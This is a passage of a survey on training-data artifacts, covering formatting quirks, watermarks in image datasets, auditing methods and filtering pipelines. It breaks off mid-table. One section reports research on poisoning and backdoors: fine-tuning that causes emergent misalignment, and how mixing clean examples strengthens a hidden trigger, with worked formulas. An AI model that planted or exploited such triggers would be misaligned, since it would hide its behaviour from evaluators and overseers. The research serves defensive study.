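In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no politically sensitive terms. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location should not affect how secure the code is. CrowdStrike suggested that this may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but did not establish the cause.

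### Formatting that looks like an unfinished document

In July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to a few formatting characters with an essay or story. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) got similar results by sending "see the below" and a dash, and suggested that the model was completing the user's message instead of answering it. Tang and colleagues cite this post as an example of a glitch token, but dashes are among the most common marks in web text, so a lack of training on them is an unlikely cause.

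The most detailed measurements come from a personal blog, Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. The blogger had Claude itself run 1,369 tests. These are the average lengths of its replies to some very short messages:

| Message | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Two number signs | 1,849 |
| Three hyphens | 1,326 |
| Three underscores | 666 |
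| Three asterisks | 254 |
| Two hyphens | 96 |
| "hi" | 34 |

In markdown, two number signs begin a heading and three hyphens draw a line across the page, while two hyphens have no special meaning. Documents usually continue after a heading or a line, so the model may have learned to add text after them. Other tests support this. When a message looked like the header of a blog file and ended with the word "post", Claude sometimes continued the word, for example as "post_id". But when an ordinary sentence broke off mid-word, Claude pointed this out in all 12 trials.

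A system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) could prevent the effect. Without one, three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials, depending on the settings. "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, with documents in 9 of 12 trials. A prompt that described Claude as chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced the count to 0 of 24. The samples are small, and commenters on Hruss's post had mixed results. One failed to reproduce the effect in more than 30 attempts in the Claude app but succeeded through the developer interface, where an application may have no system prompt.

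### Bad behavior tied to the training format

Formatting can also affect how often a model behaves badly. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It did so more often when asked to format its answer like code, as in the training examples.

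In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. These models gave misaligned answers only when the questions had a similar form to the training prompts. The team also trained a model on a mix of flawed code and safe code, adding a trigger phrase only to the flawed examples. This model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time when the prompt didn't include the phrase. With the phrase, it gave them more often than the model trained only on flawed code.

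The same problem can persist after attempts to fix it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which standard remedies, including mixing in harmless data and further training on good behavior, stopped the misalignment on ordinary prompts. It returned when the prompt contained cues from the original training, so an evaluation that uses only ordinary questions would miss it.

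### How clean data can strengthen a hidden trigger

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can even create such a cue. In their main experiment, they instructed one copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. An earlier study had shown that a model can acquire another's traits from such unrelated data when both start from the same weights, but in this experiment the second copy never answered in German.

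They then trained a new copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. It answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Three further experiments had similar results:

| Behavior measured | Trigger | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
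| Adopting a 19th-century persona after training on outdated bird names | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers after training on examples of cheating at tasks | A system prompt that encourages cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. The misalignment result is the weakest, since the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt. The persona rates are probably too high because the model that judged the answers was lenient.

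The explanation resembles the earlier example of the photographer's tag on horse photos, which was evidence for "horse" only because most other photos lacked it. If every training example has the name Michael, the German influence could be tied to either the name or the task of writing number lists. Clean lists without the name show that the influence is not tied to the task alone.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression. Let u be the part of the behavior that the model associates with the task and v the part it associates with the trigger. Each poisoned example contains both and calls for the full behavior, so its error is 1 − u − v. Each clean example contains only the task and calls for none of the behavior, so its error is u. Training also penalizes departures from the original model, which has the same effect as a extra examples against u and c extra examples against v. With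 P poisoned and C clean examples, training minimizes

P(1 − u − v)² + (C + a)u² + cv²

and the solution for v is

v = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(C + a)]

A name is a small part of a prompt, while the task affects the whole prompt and response. The model can therefore fit the poisoned examples with a smaller change if it ties the behavior to the task, so a (for the task) is much smaller than c (for the name). Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, v, the share of the behavior tied to the name, is 0.03, because almost all of the behavior is tied to the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples penalizes the tie to the task and raises v to 0.76. An ordinary chat about Michael contains the trigger but no number task, so v determines how much German appears.

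The formula also predicts that, for a fixed total number of examples, v will be highest when the data mixes poisoned and unpoisoned examples. With 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none of it was. The formula puts the peak near 50%, so it describes the overall pattern better than it predicts the exact numbers.

Other tests support the role of contrast. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine setups. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers also eliminated them. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had no effect, so the extra training time does not explain the result.

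The regression does not explain every result. Gemma 3, another small model, learned the trigger without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues also note an earlier study in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of various sizes, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. Their own language-model experiments used only two small models and poisoned data made for the purpose, so it is unknown how often this happens in ordinary training.

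It could happen by accident, though. Some developers train a new model on combined answers from several specialized models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait and its answers use a distinctive template, the template could become the trigger for that trait, because the other models' answers lack both. Testing each batch of data separately could miss this, because the trait may appear only after training on the combined data. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing templates before mixing the data, but they have not tested whether this works.

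## Auditing datasets and models for artifacts

An audit has to establish whether a mark is in the training data and whether the model uses it. Both classifiers in the horse example trained on photos with the source tag, but only one relied on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports similar differences between text models. One of its datasets, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Of ten cues that predicted the answer in MNLI, the language model BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six. Models trained to judge sentiment relied on none of the cues in their data. Counting marks in a dataset therefore identifies candidates, and testing the model shows which ones it uses.

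### Copyright notices in CommonPool

In November 2025, Lee and colleagues published an audit of CommonPool images that have English captions. They searched for copyright notices in the caption, in any text that OCR software could read in the image, and in the copyright field of the image file's EXIF metadata.

The three searches found almost entirely different images. In the sample of 4.8 million images described earlier, they produced 123,843 hits from 123,096 separate images (2.56% of the sample), so at most 747 images appeared in more than one search. An audit that checked only captions would have found 9% of the marked images.

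The share was almost the same, 2.55%, in a sample ten times as large, which contained 1.22 million marked images. That sample came from a hundredth of CommonPool, so Lee and colleagues estimate that the whole dataset has about 122 million marked images. The estimate leaves out images with captions in other languages and images that were no longer online. But the EXIF search counted any non-empty copyright field, whatever it contained.

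Most watermarks do not include a copyright notice, so the team also labeled 955 random CommonPool images by hand. They found watermarks on 106 of them (11.1%, 95% confidence interval 9–13%). In a random sample of 1,308 images from LAION-5B, 13.5% had watermarks.

### Why watermark detectors fail on web images

The researchers tested four automatic detectors on the 955 images and on a standard test set in which half the images have watermarks. Precision is the share of flagged images that have a watermark, and recall is the share of watermarked images the detector flags.

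| Detector | Precision, standard test | Recall, standard test | Precision, web images | Recall, web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, fine-tuned | 97% | 96% | 43% | 52% |
| MobileViTv2, fine-tuned | 90% | 87% | 11% | 75% |
| RolmOCR | 99% | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99% | 82% | 41% | 74% |

On the web images, YOLOv8 found 55 of the 106 watermarks and wrongly flagged 74 clean images. Its accuracy was 86.9%, lower than the 88.9% it would have scored by flagging nothing. MobileViTv2 did no better than chance, because its precision equaled the share of watermarked images in the sample.

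Part of the drop in precision is simple arithmetic. On the standard test, YOLOv8 wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the clean pictures. With the same error rates and watermarks on only 11.1% of pictures, its precision would be

(0.111 × 0.96) / (0.111 × 0.96 + 0.889 × 0.025) ≈ 83%

The fall from 83% to 43% happened because the detector also made more mistakes. It flagged 8.7% of the clean web images and missed almost half of the watermarks. Lee and colleagues found that the detectors tended to mistake other text for watermarks, and roughly half of web images contain text.

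In a collection of a billion images, 11% of them watermarked, the same detector would find about 57 million watermarked images, miss 53 million and wrongly flag 77 million clean ones. A developer who deleted every flagged image would lose more clean images than watermarked ones.

The watermark score that LAION-5B provides for every image is even less precise. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, its precision was 34% and its recall 51%. If the developers of Stable Diffusion used this score for the 50% cutoff described earlier, about half of the watermarked images would have stayed in the training data.

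### Using the source as evidence

Some websites watermark nearly all their images, so an image's domain can help identify watermarked images that a detector misses. Ma, Zhao and Bolin (2019), in *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search*, used this at Microsoft to rank watermarked images lower in search results. They grouped about 1.2 million labeled images by domain and listed every domain that had more than five images and watermarks on over 90% of them. About 4,700 of 272,000 domains qualified, including stock-photo agencies, a recipe site and a sheepskin seller. The system then treated every image from those domains as watermarked. This raised the accuracy of the team's best detector from 85.7% to 87.8%, removing about 15% of its errors.

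The 90% rule is looser than it seems, because the team had discarded clean images until they made up only about half of the set. In a separate sample of search results, about 10% of images had watermarks. If the set had the same share before the clean images were discarded, a domain that just met the 90% rule would have had watermarks on only about half of its original images. Ma and colleagues also note that a domain's contents can change over time.

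This method is harder to use on most public image datasets because they record each image's address but not the address of the page it appeared on. Many sites store their images with an outside company, so the image's address doesn't identify the site. For example, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 6% of the pairs in LAION-2B come from Shopify's image server, which many unrelated online shops use. In CommonPool, the 50 largest domains supply about 45% of the images in the audit, and 46% of those images come from companies that deliver or host content for other websites. Without the page address, an auditor can't group such images by site or check which site's terms of use apply. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page address.

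### Repeated strings and templates in text

The basic way to audit text is to count repeated strings. Software moves a window of, say, ten words through the corpus and counts how often each string appears. The Common Crawl text that *The Pile* (2021) examined has about 40 billion different 13-word strings. Storing so many strings takes a lot of memory, so Elazar and colleagues store a short numerical code for each one instead. Two strings occasionally get the same code, so some counts are slightly too high.

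The most common strings are mostly formatting and boilerplate. C4, a Google web corpus, contains ten question marks in a row about 9 million times, and blog notices about following responses to an entry are also frequent. In Common Crawl, an instruction to select a forum appears around 180,000 times. About a million captions in LAION-2B consist only of "Front Cover".

Pages that share a template and differ in only one detail are harder to find by searching for duplicates. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues noticed that certain document lengths were far more common than neighboring ones. Some of these documents came from a reverse phone lookup site that used the same text for every phone number. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents have exactly 8,194 characters because its builders cut a set of mathematics exercises to that length.

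Counting pages by source can also expose templates, but the result depends on how the auditor groups the addresses. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) let Claude Sonnet 5 query the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. The model found a machine-generated content farm of 1,408,437 documents, 5.3% of the corpus, spread over 2,851 host names. Each host averaged only 494 documents, so the scale became clear only when the model grouped the hosts under the two domains of their free hosting service.

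A native Slovak speaker then labeled documents without knowing why they had been selected. The speaker labeled 74% of 19 documents from the farm defective, compared with 8% of 25 random documents. The labels supported six of the model's seven findings. The documents for the seventh finding were no worse than the random ones.

Each run cost less than $3. The researchers also tried four simpler methods, which gave the same model a fixed sample of documents to read without tools. The best of these produced more valid findings than any run with tools, at under half the cost. But the tools gave exact counts and rules that a developer can rerun on the next version of the corpus. Šuppa and colleagues measured how often the documents the rules selected were defective, but not how many defective documents the rules missed.

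### Tracing an output to training text

When a model produces a strange phrase, an auditor with access to the training data can search for it. The search engine infini-gram sorts every position in a corpus by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the software can find and count them without reading the whole corpus.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to match the answers of the open OLMo models against their 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made of the least common words, and displays up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

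A match does not show that the document caused the output, as Liu and colleagues note themselves. The same words may appear in thousands of other documents, or the model may have combined them on its own. Other researchers have found more specific limits:

- The system merges overlapping matches before it highlights them, so a highlighted passage may not appear in the data as a whole, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026).
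- Renaming the variables in a program breaks the exact matches. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), a method that compares sets of code fingerprints ranked the true source much higher for passages of more than 15 tokens.
- When an OLMo model made moral judgments, 86% of the matching text was in its reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself, as *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports. Decisions are short, which probably explains part of the difference.

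Exact-match counts are also too low when copies differ in punctuation or line breaks. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found that a 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically returned zero matches, although the corpus contained many copies of the book. A failed query can also return zero, so Nik Khah starts every batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) allows inexact matches in corpora of similar size.

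Cost is becoming a smaller obstacle. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index and estimates that 1,500 machines could index all of Common Crawl in 19 hours. Access to training data is the larger problem, because none of these tools can trace Whisper's subtitle credits unless OpenAI releases the training files.

An auditor who lacks the training data will find a model's predictions a poor guide to whether it trained on an ordinary phrase. Nik Khah compared two families of models trained on different public corpora, using 747 sentences from novels. The family that had trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it only slightly better, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters. The signal became clear only for sentences with around a thousand copies or more. These were famous lines common in both corpora, so the effect of repetition could not be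 separated from other effects of fame.

Even with access to the training data, auditors can only sometimes predict a model's behavior from how often text occurs in it. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times and "through" follows it 950 times, a model that matched the data exactly would give "through" a probability of 95%. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared such frequencies with an open model's predictions. The two matched almost perfectly for 20% of the strings in a sample that mixed rare and common strings of different lengths, but differed widely for many others.

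Influence functions take a more direct approach. They estimate how a model's loss on one text would change if a particular example had not been in the training data:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and H describes how the gradients change with the weights. Researchers approximate H because computing it exactly is impossible for a large model.

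Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence-function estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical feature or fact. The best results were for phrases such as "there are few", where up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the feature, compared with at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were related, for example by mentioning only one of the two names in the fact. Influence functions could suggest which documents taught a model an odd phrase, but these results are too uneven to settle the question.

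### Relevance maps and searches of whole datasets

An auditor can also start from the model. Relevance maps, which led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the horse tag, divide a classifier's score among the pixels of a picture. The calculation starts with the score and works back through the network one layer at a time. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ and input i contributed zᵢⱼ to it, that input receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

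where the inner sum covers all the inputs to unit j. Suppose that a unit has a relevance of 8 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1. The first input receives 6 and the second receives 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the classifier's score.

Because examining thousands of these maps one by one is impractical, the researchers shrank them to a common size and used clustering software to group similar ones. For photos classified as horses, this produced four groups. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one for upright photos and the other for wide ones. A person then had to examine only a few examples from each group.

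The method works best for marks that stay in the same place from image to image, because the maps would be harder to group if a logo's position varied. A map also shows only which part of the image the model used. If a watermark runs across the middle of a carton photo, the map might not show whether the model used the watermark or the carton.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet categories without relying on position. A classifier's score for a category is a sum of contributions from its last layer. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of measurements varies, to rewrite this sum for each category k:

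score for k = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … + constant

Each α is the contribution of one component to the score of a given photo. For hummingbirds, one component responded to bird feeders.

For each category, a person reviewed ten components. They saw each component's five training photos where it was strongest, along with an artificial picture the software generated to activate it. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 categories.

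The team then collected web photos that showed a feature without the object, such as feeders with no hummingbird, and several ImageNet models still predicted the object. Real photos avoid the unnatural look of pasted objects, but they differ from the training photos in many other ways. The search also covered only ten components per category from a single network, so it probably missed some features.

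Newer methods need less human work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that a model connects with a category even though the two rarely appear together in unbiased data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches for shortcuts in trained vision models without needing labels for the shortcuts, but tests this only on three standard benchmarks with known shortcuts.

### Designing a counterfactual test

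All of these methods suggest what a model may be using. A counterfactual test checks it by changing the mark and keeping everything else the same. Suppose that an auditor suspects that a corner tag makes a classifier report a horse, and makes four versions of 1,000 new photos that show no horses (the results are invented):

| Version | Photos classified as "horse" |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 |
| Blank patch in the corner | 15 |
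| Unrelated text in the same style and place | 30 |
| The tag | 90 |

Adding the tag affects 85 photos, compared with leaving them unchanged. Of these effects, 60 are specific to this tag, 15 occur with any text, and 10 occur even with a blank patch, perhaps because the patch hides something useful.

The auditor should save all four versions with the same compression settings, because some vision encoders can detect differences in compression. Trying several positions and more than one kind of patch would also help, since a plain rectangle is itself unusual in a photo.

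The number of photos matters too. Suppose that 80 photos become "horse" with the tag but not with the blank patch, and 5 do the opposite. The difference is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of

√[80 + 5 − (80 − 5)² / 1000] / 1000 ≈ 0.9 points

With 50 photos, as in one ImageNet category, the standard error would be about 4 points and the result much less certain.

Removing the tag from photos that already have it shows whether the model needs it to classify them correctly, whereas adding the tag to other photos shows whether it can change the model's answer. A classifier may recognize a horse just as well without the tag and still mistake a tagged car for a horse. The control for removal is to paint over an area of the same size elsewhere in the photo, as in the earlier test of embedded text.

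An auditor who tests many marks will also get some positive results by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 harmless marks would seem to have an effect. The search for misleading logos described earlier dealt with this by measuring its final success rates on new photos. Ravuru and Srivastava split their text data in two and kept only the cues that predicted the answer in both halves.

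Text is harder to edit than pictures because removing a word can change the meaning. *UNMASK* uses one language model to rewrite each example without the cue. A short program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct answer is unchanged. The cue's effect is the average change in the probability of the suspected answer.

Even a careful edit can affect a model for reasons unrelated to the cue. Nik Khah replaced one word in each sentence with a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house". In over 90% of pairs, the original was easier for the model to predict, and the gap was about the same whether the sentence had appeared once or a hundred times in the training data. A good control is therefore a similar edit to a word unrelated to the cue.

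### A combined procedure

No single method answers both questions, but an audit could combine them in this order:

1. Label about 1,000 random items by hand. This shows how common visible marks are and how often an automatic detector is wrong on this particular data.
2. Count repeated strings, sources and document lengths across the whole dataset, and search captions, images and metadata separately.
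3. Compare how often each mark appears in different categories, to find marks that are concentrated in one of them.
4. Cluster relevance maps or examine the model's components for cues that the counts missed.
5. Run counterfactual tests on the candidates, using new items from other sources.

This would still miss rare marks that nobody thought to search for. A mark that appears on one item in 5,000 would appear on 200,000 items in a dataset of a billion, but a random sample of 1,000 items has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. Reviewers can't see compression traces or a text watermark without the right tools. Testing marks one at a time would miss a behavior that requires two of them together. When a company keeps its training data private, an outside auditor can carry out only the last two steps, and the fourth also requires access to the model's internal calculations.

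## Filtering artifacts out of training data

Many developers try to remove artifacts before training. With images this is difficult because visible words can be a shortcut, a nuisance or part of what the picture shows. Take three invented image-caption pairs:

- The cover of a novel, showing a misty landscape, with a caption that gives only the title and author.
- A wine bottle with "Rioja" on its label and the caption "bottle of Rioja on a table".
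- A mountain lake with a picture agency's watermark across it and the caption "mountain lake at sunrise".

Three common filtering rules treat them differently:

| Rule | Book cover | Wine bottle | Watermarked lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every image that contains text | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Drop images whose text matches the caption | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Mask the text and score the match with the caption again | Dropped | Kept | Kept |

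The bottle still matches most of its caption when its label is covered, but the misty landscape is unrelated to the novel's title. Masking therefore keeps the most useful pictures. However, only the first rule removes the watermark, because it discards the entire picture of the lake.

### Masking the text and scoring again

*T-MARS* turned the third rule into an algorithm in 2023:

1. A text detector finds the areas of an image that contain text, without reading them.
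2. Software fills each area with the average color of the surrounding pixels.
3. A CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption.
4. The developer keeps the half of the pairs with the highest scores and trains on the original, unmasked images.

Text matching takes about ten times as much computation as masking, because software has to read the words before it can compare them with the caption.

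The researchers sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand to see what the filter removed. About 40% of the images had text related to the caption, and in half of those the text was the only part of the image related to the caption.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Dropped by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|
| The scene (no text in the image) | 46.7% | 76 of 234 |
| Only the text | 20.7% | 95 of 103 |
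| Both the scene and the text | 19.1% | 50 of 96 |
| The scene (unrelated text in the image) | 9.8% | 29 of 67, together with the next row |
| Nothing | 3.7% | |

The filter dropped half of the sample, so random selection would have dropped about half of each group. T-MARS was very good at finding images where only the text matched. It kept 46 of the 96 mixed images, such as the wine bottle. That is no better than chance, but text matching kept only 21.

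The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for models trained on a pool of 64 million LAION pairs. Each model processed 64 million examples in total, so a model trained on half the pool went through that half twice.

| Filter | Share kept | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond LAION's own | 100% | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| Highest CLIP scores, no masking | 50% | 25.7% | 20.1% |
| Text matching | 86% | 29.1% | 23.1% |
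| T-MARS | 50% | 32.5% | 25.8% |

Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores was slightly worse than no extra filtering, so the gain came from the masking.

Captions contain clutter too, such as "(View 18 of 50)". In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to captions, removing numbers and bracketed text before scoring. On a small pool, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 5.0% to 4.8% when they kept the top 30% of pairs and raised it from 4.5% to 4.6% when they kept the top 40%. Such small differences at such low accuracy are weak evidence for or against the method.

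### Why watermarks survive

Text matching removes images whose visible text overlaps with their captions. It keeps a photo of a lake with a stock agency's watermark if the caption doesn't include the agency's name. T-MARS masks the watermark while it scores how well the picture matches the caption, but if the picture passes, the original goes into the training data with the watermark intact.

Masking text can even favor watermarked pictures. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* includes watermarks among the kinds of unrelated text that can lower a CLIP score. Suppose the picture of the lake scores 0.27 with its watermark and 0.30 without it. LAION's cutoff of 0.28 would exclude the picture, but a filter that masks the watermark first would probably keep it. In the sample of 500, T-MARS kept at least 20 of the 49 pictures with unrelated text.

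T-MARS found some evidence that text in an image does little harm if the scene matches the caption. It added different kinds of image-caption pairs to a small training set and measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added. Pairs in which only the text matched the caption did about as much harm (−0.89) as pairs with the wrong image (−0.80). Pairs in which the scene matched helped about equally whether the image had relevant text (+0.27), random text (+0.24) or no text (+0.23). However, the random text differed from image to image, so the experiment did not test marks concentrated in one category, like the carton watermark in ImageNet.

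### What a text-free dataset costs

Lin and colleagues applied the strictest rule to LAION-2B, removing every image in which their software detected text. They also kept only pairs with high CLIP and aesthetic scores and removed near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs hardly responded to words printed on a blank background. The average similarity between the images and the words printed on them was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Even unrelated images and texts have some similarity, so the new model may be almost unable to read printed text.

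The model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, higher than that of a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs (45.9%) but lower than that of OpenAI's CLIP (63.3%). Because the model had about a quarter as much data as CLIP, comparing the two doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, it lost because its training images had no text. In the smaller experiments described earlier, which kept the amount of data equal, removing images with text raised ImageNet accuracy.

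The clearer cost is in reading, as more results from the BLIP experiments described earlier show. Each model trained on 3 million pairs:

| Training pairs | Questions about text in photos (TextVQA) | Finding a photo that contains text (TextCaps) | General questions (VQAv2) | Finding an ordinary photo (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.4% | 56.3% | 71.1% | 48.9% |
| No image has text | 13.7% | 31.8% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
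| Every image has text, no caption repeats it | 14.0% | 38.1% | 71.1% | 49.6% |

When trained on images without text, the model gained at most about a point on ordinary photos and lost almost 25 points on finding photos that contain text. Most of this loss remained when the training images contained text that their captions didn't repeat. The model seems to learn to read from parrot captions, which repeat the text in the image, so a filter that removes only images with those captions spares many others but preserves little of the reading ability.

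### Image pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Recent image generators have to draw legible text, so their developers usually limit text in training images instead of banning it. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) excludes images where text appears in too many places or covers too much of the picture, and uses two models to detect watermarks. The pipeline in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) removes images with very dense or very small text because such text is hard to caption and to draw. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes deliberately including posters, banners and logos, along with synthetic pictures of clean text on varied backgrounds, which teach a model to draw letters without also showing it watermarks.

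*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures for an open dataset. The researchers started with 2.9 billion pairs and ended with 103.8 million. After removing duplicates, they excluded 2.42 million images from stock-photo sites and other blocked domains. They then used two watermark detectors to remove another 3.36 million, about 3% of what was left. They also ran the detectors on the images they had generated with other models, which can produce watermarks too.

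Earlier hand counts found watermarks on 11% to 13% of web images. MONET's figure is lower partly because its pool includes Flickr photos and synthetic images, which have fewer watermarks, but the detectors may also have missed many.

Removing duplicates before filtering out watermarks can discard clean pictures. MONET's duplicate search treats a clean photo and a watermarked copy as the same picture, and keeps the one with the better resolution and aesthetic score. If that is the watermarked copy, the later watermark filter removes it too, so neither version stays in the dataset.

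Nearly all of these pipelines also replace or supplement the web captions. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models, which differed in whether their captions repeated the words visible in an image. For a labeled diagram of a plant, one model wrote only that the poster "also contains text", while another copied out the title and most of the labels.

Captioning took about 79% of MONET's 175,000 GPU-hours, or nearly five seconds of GPU time per image, while the stage that includes watermark detection took about 14%. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), watermark detection runs only after quick checks on file format and size have removed the obvious failures. The whole pipeline handles roughly 1,000 images a second on eight GPU servers, so a billion images would take about 12 days.

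CLIP scores are still in use. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing pairs with low similarity and discarding heavily compressed images, which should reduce the variety of compression traces. *TuringViT* (2026) trains a CLIP-style encoder on rewritten captions for images from LAION-2B and another web dataset. Several models write captions for each image, and a CLIP-based score favors the caption that best distinguishes the image from others. The image filter checks resolution, blur, texture and shape, but not text. A caption that quotes a book's unique title distinguishes its cover very well, so this selection method could bring parrot captions back.

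The newer filter in *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) may have the same weakness. It keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, then replaces phrases in each caption and favors pairs whose scores change sharply. This should reward captions with accurate details, but it could also reward captions whose words are printed in the image, because replacing a printed word would lower the score too.

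### Separating a page's text from its boilerplate

On a web page, the boilerplate and the article are separate pieces of text, so software can delete one and keep the other. Typical extractors judge each block of a page by its length, its share of common function words (such as "the") and its link density:

link density = characters inside links / all characters in the block

The menu "Home, Products, About us, Contact" has a link density close to 1. A 400-character paragraph with one 20-character link has a link density of 0.05.

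These features explain the typical mistakes. A list of recommended links looks like a menu, table cells are short, and program code contains few function words.

In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced the rules with a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters. Their software first strips styling and shortens long blocks, which cuts an average page from 44,706 tokens to 5,735. The model then labels each block "main" or "other", and it cannot invent text because it can output only these labels.

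Running even a small model on all 300 billion pages in Common Crawl would be too expensive. Ma and colleagues therefore group pages that share a template, run the model on one page per group, and turn its decisions into rules for the rest. The model processes only 0.4% of the pages, but one mistake can affect a whole group, about 250 pages on average.

What counts as main content is also a choice. The team's guidelines keep user comments and author information but drop timestamps and view counts.

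### Line rules and repeated text

Some boilerplate survives extraction, so developers add rules for individual lines and pages. The best-known rules, from Google's C4 corpus, delete lines that mention JavaScript, cookie policies or terms of use, and lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. They also delete whole pages that are too short or that contain placeholder text or a curly bracket, which is common in code.

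*The FineWeb Datasets* reports tests of the main rules separately, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained for the purpose. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, but it deleted about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together gave a larger gain and deleted only about 7%, so FineWeb uses those and omits the punctuation rule. The rules on cookie policies and JavaScript, which target boilerplate most directly, each removed less than 0.5% of tokens, and the team did not train models to test them individually.

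The builders then wrote three milder rules of their own. These delete a page if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens)
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines (12.5%)
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%)

Together, the filters removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They probably also removed some poems, recipes and long lists.

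Removing near-copies of whole pages requires a different method. FineWeb's software compares the five-word sequences in two pages. If a share s of them match, the probability that it treats the pages as duplicates is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method has a 77% chance of matching two pages that share three quarters of their sequences, and a 5% chance if they share half. It can therefore catch thousands of template pages that differ only in a phone number, but not two long articles that share only a cookie notice.

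Removing more duplicates can make training data worse. When the team removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, they deleted up to 90% of the oldest ones. A model trained on what was left of one old snapshot did worse than a model trained on the deleted part. The remaining pages had more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better.

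### How much the extractor matters

Several groups have trained models on the same pages processed with different extractors. Their tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row:

| Study | Model size | Common Crawl's own text | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
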